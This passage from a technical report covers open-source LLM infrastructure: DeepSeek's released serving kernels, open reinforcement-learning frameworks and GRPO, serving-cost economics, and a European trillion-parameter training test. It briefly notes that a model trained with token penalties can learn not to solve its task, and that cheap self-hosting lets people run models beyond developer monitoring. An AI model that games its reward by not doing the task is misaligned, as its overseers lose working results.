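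DeepEP is the most likely example of released code that saved others work. Its kernels depend on how many of the GPU's processors handle communication, how large each transfer is, and how traffic moves between two kinds of link. DeepSeek had worked these out on its own cluster and used low-level instructions to keep the transfers from slowing other kernels. The SGLang team used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB directly and didn't have to repeat that work.

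The timing is weaker evidence of the code's effect than it looks, because R1 had become hugely popular in January. That gave engineers a much stronger reason to work on the problem, and some would have made progress without DeepSeek's code. Besides code, the February release included a profile of how long each kernel took, so SGLang's developers could compare their system with DeepSeek's step by step. For example, their combine step seemed to take twice as long as DeepSeek's. They traced this to their shorter texts, which made attention finish early and left the communication kernel waiting for the network. When they slowed attention down artificially, the difference disappeared.

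SGLang's developers had to work some things out for themselves. DeepEP's prefill kernel makes the server's CPU wait until the GPU has received the number of tokens to expect. If the program starts the communication first, the GPU has no computation to run during that wait and sits idle, so the developers learned to submit the computation first. They also wrote code to separate prefill from decode, load new copies of experts without stopping the engine, and free GPU memory sooner.

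SGLang's developers were unusually well prepared for this because they already had a version of data-parallel attention. Their post names 21 contributors from the project and thanks engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other organisations. Red Hat (2025), which works on vLLM, describes how separate phases and expert parallelism cause a "combinatorial explosion" of possible designs, each with its own kernels. A hosting company without comparable engineers would have gained little from DeepEP in March but could install SGLang in May.

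DeepSeek's serving code evidently helped some of the most capable developers of serving engines, although Cottier had expected published training code to do little for well-staffed developers. The code was more specialised than GPT-3's training code, and these developers had the GPUs to use it. The case is weaker evidence about training code, because testing a rebuilt training framework would have cost more than SGLang's developers spent testing their engine. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per hour.

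Other projects soon adopted the same components. In July 2025, SGLang's developers used the same design to serve Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 128 H200 GPUs (LMSYS, *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism*, 2025). vLLM also added its own version of wide expert parallelism. In *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, Finn credits DeepEP with setting the modern form of these communication kernels. NVIDIA developed HybridEP as a branch of DeepEP, and Reflection later used HybridEP to train Beam.

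## Open code for reinforcement learning at scale, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a paper on its training, but no training code. It also withheld the datasets (Fortune, 2025). Few people outside the largest labs had then made reinforcement learning work on a large language model. Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, which announced an attempt to reproduce R1's training, listed the best settings among the unknowns. Within two months, two groups had published the code and data they had used to train 32-billion-parameter models that outscored a similar one from DeepSeek.

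### How a model learns from its own answers

As in Beam's training, reinforcement learning pairs a serving engine with the training framework. The engine generates several answers, or rollouts, to each question. A scorer grades them, for example by comparing a result with the known answer or by running a program against tests. The training framework then changes the weights to make the better answers more likely, and the engine needs the new weights for the next round.

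DeepSeek's method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares answers to the same question:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question four times and is right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so the trainer makes the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates advantages with a second model, usually about as large as the first.

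A longer version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* describes the company's reinforcement learning software. vLLM generates answers, other modules score them, and a training module updates the model's weights using DualPipe. Running code to check an answer is slow, so the system does it while the GPUs do other work. After each GPU phase, the system moves the model used in that phase to system memory or disk to make room for the next.

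### Getting new weights to the engine

ByteDance's framework, verl, is older than R1. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trained on people's preferences usually scores the responses. verl uses existing frameworks such as Megatron-LM for training and vLLM for generation.

Training and generation work best when the model is divided differently for each. Training needs a lot of memory per parameter, so verl might split each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model among eight GPUs. Decoding spends most of its time reading memory, and four copies of the model on two GPUs each can generate answers faster than one copy on eight. In one test, the two-way split reduced generation time by 60 per cent. But using different splits means the software has to rearrange the weights in every round.

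Moving a 70-billion-parameter model's weights from training to generation means transferring 140 GB. According to Sheng and colleagues, this can take up to 36.4 per cent of a round when the two stages run on separate GPUs. verl can run both stages on the same GPUs, and it groups the GPUs so that each can reuse the weights it already holds. This shortened the switch between stages by up to 78 seconds, or 89 per cent, for 70-billion-parameter models.

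On clusters of up to 128 A100s, verl processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as many tokens per second as earlier public systems. The largest gain was over Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner, which generated text without a KV cache. With PPO, verl was on average 3.25 times as fast as OpenRLHF, another public framework. Sheng and colleagues made every answer 1,024 tokens long to be fair to systems without continuous batching. Their tests therefore did not measure the effect of uneven answer lengths, which became a bigger problem with reasoning models. ByteDance later used verl to train its reasoning model Seed-Thinking-v1.5.

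In September 2025, Moonshot AI published checkpoint-engine, a program that only transfers weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2 model has about a trillion parameters, which take up a terabyte at one byte each. The company reported that checkpoint-engine could update the model on thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. The program sends the weights in pieces, and each inference engine copies the parts it needs while the next piece is being sent.

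*AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a sparse transfer of the weights, and slime, a framework from the Chinese company Zhipu, can send only the changes. This can save a lot of traffic because a single update is often too small to change a 2-byte weight.

### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In a synchronous system, the engine finishes a batch of answers and the trainer updates the weights before the engine starts the next batch. Every answer comes from the current model, but GPUs sit idle until the longest answer is finished. Continuous batching can't use this idle time, because the next questions have to wait for the new weights.

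An asynchronous system runs generation and training on separate GPUs so that both can continue at the same time. The drawback is stale data. The weights may have changed several times by the time an answer reaches the trainer, so the trainer may be correcting mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

GRPO and PPO have a partial safeguard against this. For each token they calculate

ratio = probability under the current weights ÷ probability when the model wrote it

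and stop pushing once the ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10 and now has 0.13, the ratio is 1.3, and the trainer leaves it alone. The older the data, the more tokens are past the limit and the less the model learns from each answer.

AReaL, from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, further adapts PPO to stale data. Its developers used it to train reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Relax* (2026), which presents another asynchronous system, cites a speedup of up to 2.77 times for AReaL's training. *MOLT* (2026) describes a framework small enough for one researcher to read in full. The framework's asynchronous mode was 2.40 times as fast as its synchronous mode, and training was stable for a 30-billion-parameter MoE model that uses tools.

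Running two groups of GPUs at the same time instead of in turn can at most double the speed, so some of these gains must have another source, probably that the engines no longer wait for the longest answers. The operator still has to divide the GPUs so that neither group waits for the other. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) examine this problem in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. The right division changes as answers grow longer, which may be why Reflection's ratio of generating to training chips varied.

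Prime Intellect, an American startup, built its asynchronous framework prime-rl for models that work through many steps and use tools. It trained INTELLECT-3 with prime-rl on up to 512 H200 GPUs. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes an MoE model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The team published the model with all the software they used to create it. They started from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, so the release covers the later stages of training but not the pretraining.

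### When engine and trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the engine and the trainer give the same token slightly different probabilities. They use different kernels and batch sizes, and often different number formats, all of which affect rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is one study of the problem. The mismatch can be worse in MoE models, because a tiny difference can make the router pick another expert.

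LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* gives a figure from a training run on a 285-billion-parameter model in April 2026. At the first step, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by about 0.023, or about 2.3 per cent per token. That sounds harmless, but the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the errors were independent, then over 4,096 tokens, the longest answer in that run, they would typically add up to

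0.023 × √4,096 = 1.47

Since e^1.47 is about 4, the engine and the trainer would disagree about the whole answer by a factor of about four.

The trainer's formulas assume that the answers occur as often as its own probabilities predict. If the engine produces some tokens too often, the trainer gives them too much influence. The updated model then generates the next answers, so errors can build up over many rounds until the model's scores collapse.

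The usual correction is to multiply each token's effect by

w = trainer's probability ÷ engine's probability

If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.02 and the trainer gives it 0.01, the token appears twice as often as it should, and w halves its effect. A token with a very low probability in the engine can have a very large w, so truncated importance sampling caps w. Masked importance sampling instead discards tokens whose w is outside a set range. For MoE models, rollout routing replay records which experts the engine used and makes the trainer use the same ones.

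Developers can also remove the difference altogether. LMSYS (2025) reports that RadixArk's framework Miles reduced the difference to exactly zero, partly by using batch-invariant kernels. Miles builds on slime, which connects Megatron-LM to SGLang and which Zhipu has used to train its GLM models since GLM-4.5. LMSYS also reports that most of Miles's recent additions were contributed back to slime.

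Exact agreement between generation and training slows a run. In the DeepSeek-V4 run, making certain operations repeatable alone reduced speed by 10 to 15 per cent. LMSYS accepted some mismatch, using one-byte numbers for generation and two-byte numbers for training, and relied on routing replay. Rewards and test scores rose steadily on 32 GPUs, but LMSYS gives no results for a run without this correction, so its contribution is unknown. Reasoning models also often write answers far longer than the run's 4,096 tokens.

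### What the reproductions of R1 achieved

DeepSeek had also applied reinforcement learning to a smaller public model, Qwen2.5-32B, which gave outsiders an affordable baseline. In March 2025, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua trained the same model with their own method. *DAPO* (2025) reports a score of 50 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's version. One of their changes to GRPO was to skip questions that the model always or never got right, since these have no effect on the weights. The researchers published the dataset and their training code, which was built on verl.

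*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), from the same month, also beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a second mathematics test and a set of science questions. It used plain PPO and published its code, settings, data and weights. It took a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's model, and DAPO took half as many, but steps can differ in size, so neither figure measures how much computation was saved.

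Open-Reasoner-Zero set PPO's λ parameter to 1, a setting that many people had wrong. λ controls how far PPO relies on its second model's predictions instead of the final reward. In the longer version of its paper, DeepSeek reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics test with λ at 0.95, the default in most public code, and nearly as well with λ at 1. Anyone who had kept the default could have concluded that PPO was unsuitable for reasoning.

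These projects confirmed that reinforcement learning alone can teach a base model to reason much better, but they did not reproduce R1. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's full-size version of the experiment, has 671 billion parameters and scored 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024.

Hugging Face's own attempt had three parts: train small models on R1's answers (a technique called distillation), repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then repeat the whole process from base model to finished one. The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, marks only the first part as complete, in May 2025. The result was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 350,000 of R1's worked solutions:

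| Test | Hugging Face's 7B model | DeepSeek's 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The lead on AIME means little, because two measurements of the same weights have differed by more than three times the gap between the two models. DeepSeek reported an AIME score of 55.5 per cent for its 7-billion-parameter model, while Hugging Face measured 50.8 per cent.

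By 2026, public code could train models larger than R1. RadixArk used Miles to train GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on programming tasks using 64 GB300 GPUs. The median time for the first 30 measured steps was 263 seconds per step. The run did not test DeepSeek's claims about R1.

### Published code, rented training and Beam's recipes

A researcher who doubts DAPO's result can inspect its data, change one of its methods and train again. Open-Reasoner-Zero also has published weights, so people can check its final scores without any training. Frameworks such as verl and AReaL mainly help people train their own models, and contain no particular result to check.

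People who use open reinforcement learning code still need GPUs and engineers. In October 2025, the startup Thinking Machines Lab launched a rental service called Tinker as an alternative. A customer's program, which can run on a laptop, calls one function to generate text, another to calculate gradients and a third to update the weights. The customer chooses the data and the scoring, while Thinking Machines runs the GPUs and the software that divides the model among them. Tinker uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights that customers can download.

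Fireworks AI sells a similar service for GLM-5.2 and argues that the infrastructure, not the algorithm, was always the hard part of reinforcement learning on very large models. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the work on mismatch supports it. Prime Intellect offers both public code, prime-rl, and hosted training, which Brown (2026) presents together in *Modern Post-Training*.

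Renting a training service such as Tinker makes it easier to build models but is less useful for checking published results. If a researcher publishes a Tinker script and its data, others can pay to repeat the experiment, but only while the service offers the same model. They also can't examine the service's software, so if they get different results, they may be unable to tell whether the software has changed.

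Reflection AI took a third approach with Beam in October 2026. The company released recipes for fine-tuning the model and, Deutscher reports, a small drafter model that speeds up Beam by proposing text for it to check. Recipes for improving Beam with its own output were to follow. According to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*, the company had planned since 2025 to publish weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines private, so that it could sell AI systems to companies and governments.

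Reflection kept back a very large part of the work. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. Four weeks on 10,500 GPUs is about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as Beam's main pretraining run. Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a model trained this way can learn not to solve the task, and that a very large amount of reinforcement learning prevents this. Anyone with the weights can count the tokens Beam uses, but testing Antonoglou's explanation on Beam would require the practice tasks and the system that ran the rollouts. Deutscher's account of the release mentions neither.

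## The falling cost of running large open models, 2025 to 2026

When SGLang's developers rebuilt DeepSeek's serving system in May 2025, the H100s that generated the answers cost about $0.20 per million output tokens, and each user received about 11 tokens per second. A year later, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reported a cost of $0.156 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. But it also ran on newer chips, used smaller number formats and had a different design, so the two figures can't show how much public software contributed. Tests that change fewer things at once give a better estimate of that contribution.

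### Speed per user and speed per chip

Shan and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs InferenceX, a public benchmark of serving speed formerly called InferenceMAX. LMSYS's *SGLang and NVIDIA Accelerating SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX and GB200 Together* (2025) describes early work on it. The benchmark reports a curve for each chip and engine because an operator can trade speed per user for total output.

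A simplified model shows how. Suppose a decode step takes w milliseconds however many people are using the GPU, mostly to read the weights, plus k milliseconds for each of b users. If each step produces one token per user, then

tokens per second per user = 1,000 ÷ (w + k × b)

tokens per second per GPU = 1,000 × b ÷ (w + k × b)

With w = 6, k = 0.1 and 140 users, a step takes 20 milliseconds, so each user gets 50 tokens per second and the GPU produces 7,000. To give each user 150 tokens per second, the GPU has to finish a step in 6.7 milliseconds. It can then serve only about 7 users and produces about 1,000 tokens per second in total. Real curves can be steeper. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

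The point an engineer picks on the curve also determines how large a gain an announcement can truthfully report. If better kernels reduce w from 6 to 4, the GPU's output at 50 tokens per second per user rises from 7,000 to 8,000, a gain of 14 per cent. At 150 tokens per second per user, it rises from 1,000 to 4,000, a fourfold increase.

Another difficulty is deciding which tokens to count. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports two speeds for the older DeepSeek-R1 on two GB300s, both with four-bit weights and 2,000-token prompts. Each GPU handled 22,476 tokens per second when it only processed prompts, but 3,072 when it also generated 1,000-token answers.

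InferenceX originally used short, separate requests, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) argues that these no longer resemble real traffic, and introduces a test that replays recorded coding-agent sessions. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. According to vLLM (2026), the median request in AgentX has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, and the engine can reuse cached results for more than 96 per cent of the input.

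Speeds that include cached tokens can be very high. Simpson reports that vLLM serves DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in September 2026, at 954,000 tokens per second per GB300. The model uses 8 billion active parameters for each input token, so computing every token from scratch would take 954,000 × 2 × 8 billion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. That is six times a GB200's peak with two-byte numbers, and more than an engine could plausibly get from a GB300 even with four-bit numbers, so most of the tokens must have come from the cache.

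### The same model on the same chip

PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* compares SGLang's speed at V4 Pro's release in April 2026 with its speed in June. The tests used four-bit weights, 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. Some used multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts extra tokens and checks them.

| Chip | Tokens per second per user | Multi-token prediction | Increase in output per GPU |
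| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB300 | 40 | Off | 2.1 times |
| GB300 | 80 | On | 2.6 times |
| B300 | 30 | Off | 2.9 times |
| B300 | 90 | On | 2.9 times |

The announcement's headline figure is a fivefold increase in throughput, from 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GB300 at about 50 tokens per second per user, but it compares April's system without multi-token prediction to June's system with it. Even the smaller gains in the table may come partly from lower numerical precision. The weights already used four bits, but the developers added an option to round the experts' activations from eight bits to four, with what they call negligible loss of accuracy.

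Much of the work was tuning and fixing errors. On the GB300s, the developers spread the experts over more GPUs and changed the ratio of prefill to decode servers. In one run, a one-line correction to a number format raised the share of drafted tokens the model accepted from 57 to 70 per cent. vLLM's developers found that one setting could raise the B300's total output on agent traffic by up to 93 per cent. The setting limits how much of a long prompt the engine processes in one step, so that short requests don't wait for the whole prompt to finish.

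For vLLM on the B200, Shan and colleagues measured a smaller gain from software alone, 1.7 times between launch and 5 June at 50 tokens per second per user. In December 2025 the vLLM team reported a similar gain on H200s, from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek's earlier models, but gave no speed per user. That version of vLLM used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and the load-balancing method that DeepSeek had published in February.

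The largest speedup was on AMD's MI355X, which also started out slowest. V4 Pro initially produced one or two tokens per second per user on the chip, which Shan and colleagues call unusable. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had made SGLang more than 100 times as fast, mainly by replacing general PyTorch code with kernels written for the chip. They also switched the experts from eight-bit to four-bit weights.

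The same caution applies to vLLM's speed on V4.1 Flash, which Simpson reports rose 5.3-fold on AgentX in three weeks, at 150 tokens per second per user. At such a demanding speed, a moderate saving per step can multiply the number of users served. vLLM was also new to the model's unusual attention, and developers have to write and tune kernels again for each new design. Part of a gain like this only recovers efficiency that vLLM already had on older models, so multiplying the gains from one model to the next would exaggerate the progress.

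Some speed-ups also change the model's calculations. LMSYS sped up prefill for V4.1 Flash by having the later layers process only the end of the prompt. With 8,000-token prompts, this made prefill 1.56 times as fast on eight H200s and 1.37 times as fast on four GB300s. LMSYS describes the method as an approximation and says its effect on quality needs testing.

A faster engine can produce wrong output. Nvidia had written part of TensorRT-LLM for models with an internal width of 4,096, while V4 Pro's is 7,168. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the engine ran at its default settings but produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis found the fault and was able to write the correction itself because the code was public.

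### Newer chips and smaller numbers

SGLang's tests of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 roughly isolate the effect of a new chip. In May 2025, each H100 decoded about 2,800 tokens per second with 2,000-token prompts. In June, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 on the GB200, 2.7 times as many. The second part of that report, published in September, reported 9,087 with the older number formats and 13,386 with eight-bit attention and four-bit experts.

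If the June test also used the older formats, the total gain breaks down as

2.7 (chip) × 1.2 (three months of software) × 1.5 (smaller numbers) = 4.8 (rounded)

The chip's share of the improvement also depends on software, since SGLang's developers had to adapt the engine to the chip before they measured anything. Four-bit arithmetic requires both software support and a newer chip, because the H100 has no circuits for it. The posts' headline results leave out speed per user, so the breakdown may not hold at every such speed. However, the vLLM project reports that engineers at Meta and Nvidia found a similar difference with vLLM. They measured 10,100 tokens per second per GB200 for 2,000-token prompts and answers, 4.6 times the H200 figure from December.

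The move from the GB200 to the GB300 brought a smaller gain. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports 1.4 to 1.6 times the throughput at the same latency. With 128,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers, the GB300 reached only 226 tokens per second per GPU.

Nvidia's latest chip, Vera Rubin, appears to be a much larger improvement. In October vLLM (2026) reported that it had 7.8 times the GB200's throughput on AgentX at the same speed per user. Rubin has 5 times the four-bit arithmetic speed, about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth and 1.7 times the bandwidth between chips. None of these alone accounts for the 7.8-fold gain, but it can arise because throughput falls steeply as speed per user rises. Simpson cites a Rubin result for V4.1 Flash that is 58 times the GB300's at 387 tokens per second per user, but the older chip can probably serve very few users at that speed.

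Faster chips cost more. A chip with 4.8 times the output lowers the cost per token only if an hour on it costs less than 4.8 times as much.

### Models that need less work

DeepSeek redesigned V4.1 Flash to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In most language models, each layer computes its own keys and values, so every input token must pass through all the layers. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* explains that this model's upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20. Apart from some local attention, the model can therefore process the prompt using only the lower 20 layers. It uses 8 billion active parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, compared with 37 billion for both in DeepSeek-V3.

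The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes sharing one cache across several layers and storing it in four-bit numbers. The long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than DeepSeek-V3's 70,272. For AgentX's median request, that is 126 MB instead of 10 GB.

DeepSeek's prices have fallen most where the design changed most. The new DeepSeek prices are from Franzen (2026) in VentureBeat, and the prices for Opus 5, a closed model from Anthropic, are from vLLM. The last column shows the cost, at these prices, of a request with 142,000 input tokens, 96 per cent of them cached, and 444 output tokens.

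| Model | Cached input, per million | New input, per million | Output, per million | One request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.023 |
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.0015 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.0031 |
| Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5 | $25 | $0.108 |

R1 couldn't process a text this long, so its row shows only the effect of the prices. Off-peak, new input and output cost a little over a quarter of what they did for R1, but cached input costs 47 times less. Cached input made up four-fifths of the price of the R1 request, so it accounts for most of the fifteenfold fall. DeepSeek attributes the reduction to the smaller cache and the new architecture.

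Prices can fall without costs falling, however. At R1's prices, DeepSeek's theoretical revenue in February 2025 was 6.5 times what its GPUs cost, so competition could have forced a large price cut even without technical progress. V4.1 Flash has a permissive licence, so any host can download the weights and undercut DeepSeek. The public figures don't show how much of the fall in price came from competition.

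### From tokens per second to dollars

The conversion from speed to cost is

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization)

where utilization is the share of the measured speed that real customers use. In vLLM's AgentX test of V4 Pro, 12 GB300s processed 83,000 tokens per second each and gave users at least 58.3 tokens per second 90 per cent of the time. They cost $27.72 per hour to own and run. At full load, they process 3.59 billion tokens an hour for $0.0077 per million.

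The cost doubles to $0.015 at half load and reaches $0.077 at a tenth of full load. DeepSeek charges twice as much at busy times, which encourages customers to send requests when its chips would otherwise be idle. A company that buys servers for its own staff can't use outside requests to keep them busy at night.

The $0.0077 mostly pays for cached input. If the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, and the median request is typical, the same servers cost about $2.50 per million output tokens. Shan and colleagues' figure of $0.156 is for the same model on the same type of chip at a similar speed per user, but with 8,000-token prompts.

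### The price gap between open and closed models

By vLLM's calculation, the tokens those 12 GPUs process in an hour would cost $2,926 at Opus 5's prices, 106 times the hourly cost of the GPUs. The ratio is 85 for MiniMax M3 and 14.6 for Kimi K3, two other open models. These ratios compare Anthropic's price with another company's cost, so only the Anthropic figure includes profit, research and idle chips.

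The price of the request in the table is about 70 times as high with Opus 5 as with V4.1 Flash off-peak, and 35 times as high at peak hours. These ratios don't account for quality. V4.1 Flash beat Opus 5 on some benchmarks, but Franzen reports that early outside tests suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. A model that needs several attempts or longer answers loses some of its price advantage. Anthropic's serving costs are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap reflects a larger model and how much is profit margin.

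### How close vLLM comes to DeepSeek's engine

On a rack of 72 GB300s, the open-source engine vLLM decodes DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at a speed within 6 per cent of DeepSeek's own engine, DeepInfer, according to Simpson. The result tests the assumption, which vLLM describes as common in a 2026 post, that the best serving performance requires proprietary software. DeepSeek's engine suits this comparison well because outsiders can run the same model. vLLM published the result on 23 October, six weeks after the model came out. SGLang had come about as close in May 2025, but in a partly simulated test more than four months after DeepSeek-V3's release.

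The two engines are not independent, though. vLLM's recommended settings for these chips use expert kernels from DeepGEMM and attention kernels from FlashMLA, both published by DeepSeek. The small gap shows that outsiders can assemble a competitive engine when a lab shares the hardest parts of its own. It is weak evidence of how far public code is from the engines of OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't share those parts.

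A service also needs more than fast decoding. On 20 October, DeepSeek published part of DeepInfer, for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. According to PyTorchKR's *DeepInfer* (2026), the release omits the system for storing KV caches, the separate deployment of prefill and decode, and load balancing between copies of the model. DeepSeek's accompanying notes mention about 100 PiB of cache storage. At 890 bytes per token, that could hold up to 127 trillion tokens, most of the 155 trillion that one cluster processes in a day. vLLM can also keep caches on disk, but a host still has to buy the disks and learn to run them.

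Private improvements can still be worth a lot on a chip that the public engines have not fully exploited. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) announces V4.1 Flash serving on the B200 at three times vLLM's peak throughput, and at twice the speed per user with more than a hundred sessions. The company is promoting its own product, and vLLM's developers may close the gap. Even so, serving at a third of a competitor's cost for a few months would be valuable to a large host.

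### Who gains

Open serving code gives all hosting companies an engine they could hardly afford to write, so they compete on how well they use it. DigitalOcean served DeepSeek V3.2 with vLLM at up to 230 tokens per second per user, more than four times the speed of most other hosts, though any of them could have installed the same program.

Users get lower prices as long as hosts compete. Chip makers benefit too, and Nvidia and AMD lend engineers to vLLM and SGLang. Lower prices don't seem to have reduced the demand for chips so far. One DeepSeek cluster now processes about 200 times as many tokens per day as the company's whole service did in February 2025, if DeepSeek still counts tokens the same way.

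The same progress helps people who want to run a model where its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. At any speed, they need enough memory to hold the weights. V4.1 Flash takes at least 614 GB, which a server with eight H200s can supply. A lone user would gain little from better batching, but someone running many agents at once could use such a server's full capacity. In vLLM's test, two B300s ran MiniMax M3, a model with 428 billion parameters, for 24 concurrent agent sessions. The chips cost $4.52 per hour, or $108 a day, less than half what Cottier estimated for running a single copy of BLOOM in 2022.

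## Trillion-parameter training outside the leading labs, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Marco Ciccone of Canada's Vector Institute opened a talk on public supercomputers with the line that pretraining large language models "is a job for privileged researchers". Ciccone (2025), in *BOOM*, asked whether only large companies could train frontier models, and pointed to academic teams that had reached 70 billion parameters. Much larger models already existed, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 with about a trillion parameters, but developers usually train such models on clusters they own or rent for themselves. In November 2026 the European consortium EUROPA reported that, in a test, it had run training for a model of nearly a trillion parameters at a practical speed on a shared public machine, using public code. It had not yet trained the model.

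### The EUROPA test

The European Commission launched its Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 to obtain an open European model with more than 400 billion parameters. In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is computing time, which Domyn (2026) puts at up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, for one year.

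The consortium, which also includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer Society, describes its test in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026). It ran the test on JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine in Jülich, Germany, and chose TorchTitan because it could adjust small details of the training setup in that framework. TorchTitan had grown considerably by then, and Meta's PyTorch team lists support for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and five kinds of parallelism in *TorchTitan Update* (2026).

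The test model has 951.9 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active, in 74 layers with 384 experts each. If each expert consists of three 6,144 × 1,792 matrices, as is usual, the experts hold about 939 billion parameters in total. The router sends each token to 8 experts per layer, so a token uses about 20 billion expert parameters, plus the 13 billion outside the experts.

JUPITER is an awkward machine for training such a model. Each node has four of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which join a GPU with 96 GB of memory to a CPU with 120 GB. A GPU and its CPU can exchange 900 GB per second, but the links between nodes carry only about 25 GB per second for each GPU. At two bytes per parameter, sending the whole model to one GPU over such a link would take 76 seconds.

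The consortium increased throughput from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU on 384 GPUs, enough for one copy of the model.

### What the consortium changed

One of the three main changes the consortium names concerns Muon, a newer way of updating weights, which the model uses alongside a version of Adam. Adam updates each weight from that weight's own history, so a GPU can update any slice of the model by itself. Muon needs the gradients of a whole matrix, because it uses a series of matrix multiplications to stop a few strong directions from dominating the update. If the framework has split the matrix across GPUs, they must first send each other the missing parts. 4o4-ai's *Advancing Emerging Optimizers for Accelerated LLM Training with NVIDIA Megatron* describes Nvidia's remedy, which gives each GPU complete layers to update but makes the transfers unequal in size. EUROPA placed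 the weights with a TorchTitan feature called FlexShard, apparently on the same principle, and removed most of the optimizer's communication.

Another change moved saved activations from the GPU to the CPU. Even a program that recalculates most activations has to keep a starting point for each layer. For one text of 65,536 tokens, the length used in the test, these starting points take up

65,536 × 6,144 × 74 × 2 bytes = 59.6 GB

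The model states also take up to 40 GB per GPU, at 16 bytes per parameter, so a GPU processing a full text by itself would run out of memory. The fast link between GPU and CPU makes it convenient to keep the activations in CPU memory until the backward pass. Moving 60 GB of activations takes a fraction of a second, while a GPU needs about 50 seconds to process the corresponding tokens at the final speed. CPU memory is still tight, because JUPITER's CPUs have a quarter of the memory that Nvidia offers with this chip.

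The remaining change freed about 14 GiB on every GPU, roughly a sixth of its memory. A GPU runs work in parallel queues called streams, and PyTorch keeps a separate pool of memory for each. FSDP normally prepares to gather a layer's weights on one stream while another does the computing, and memory freed on one stream is not readily available to the other. EUROPA turned on an option that moves the preparation to the computing stream, so both use the same pool, but the preparation can no longer run during other computation.

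The consortium says all three changes led to contributions to TorchTitan and PyTorch. Other owners of GH200s are the most likely to benefit. Ciccone lists two public supercomputers besides JUPITER that use the chips: Alps in Switzerland, with about 10,000, and Isambard in Britain, with 5,448.

### What the speed is worth

By the 6ND rule, each token takes 6 × 32.8 billion, or about 197 billion, operations. The GPU's peak is about 989 teraFLOPs with two-byte numbers, so

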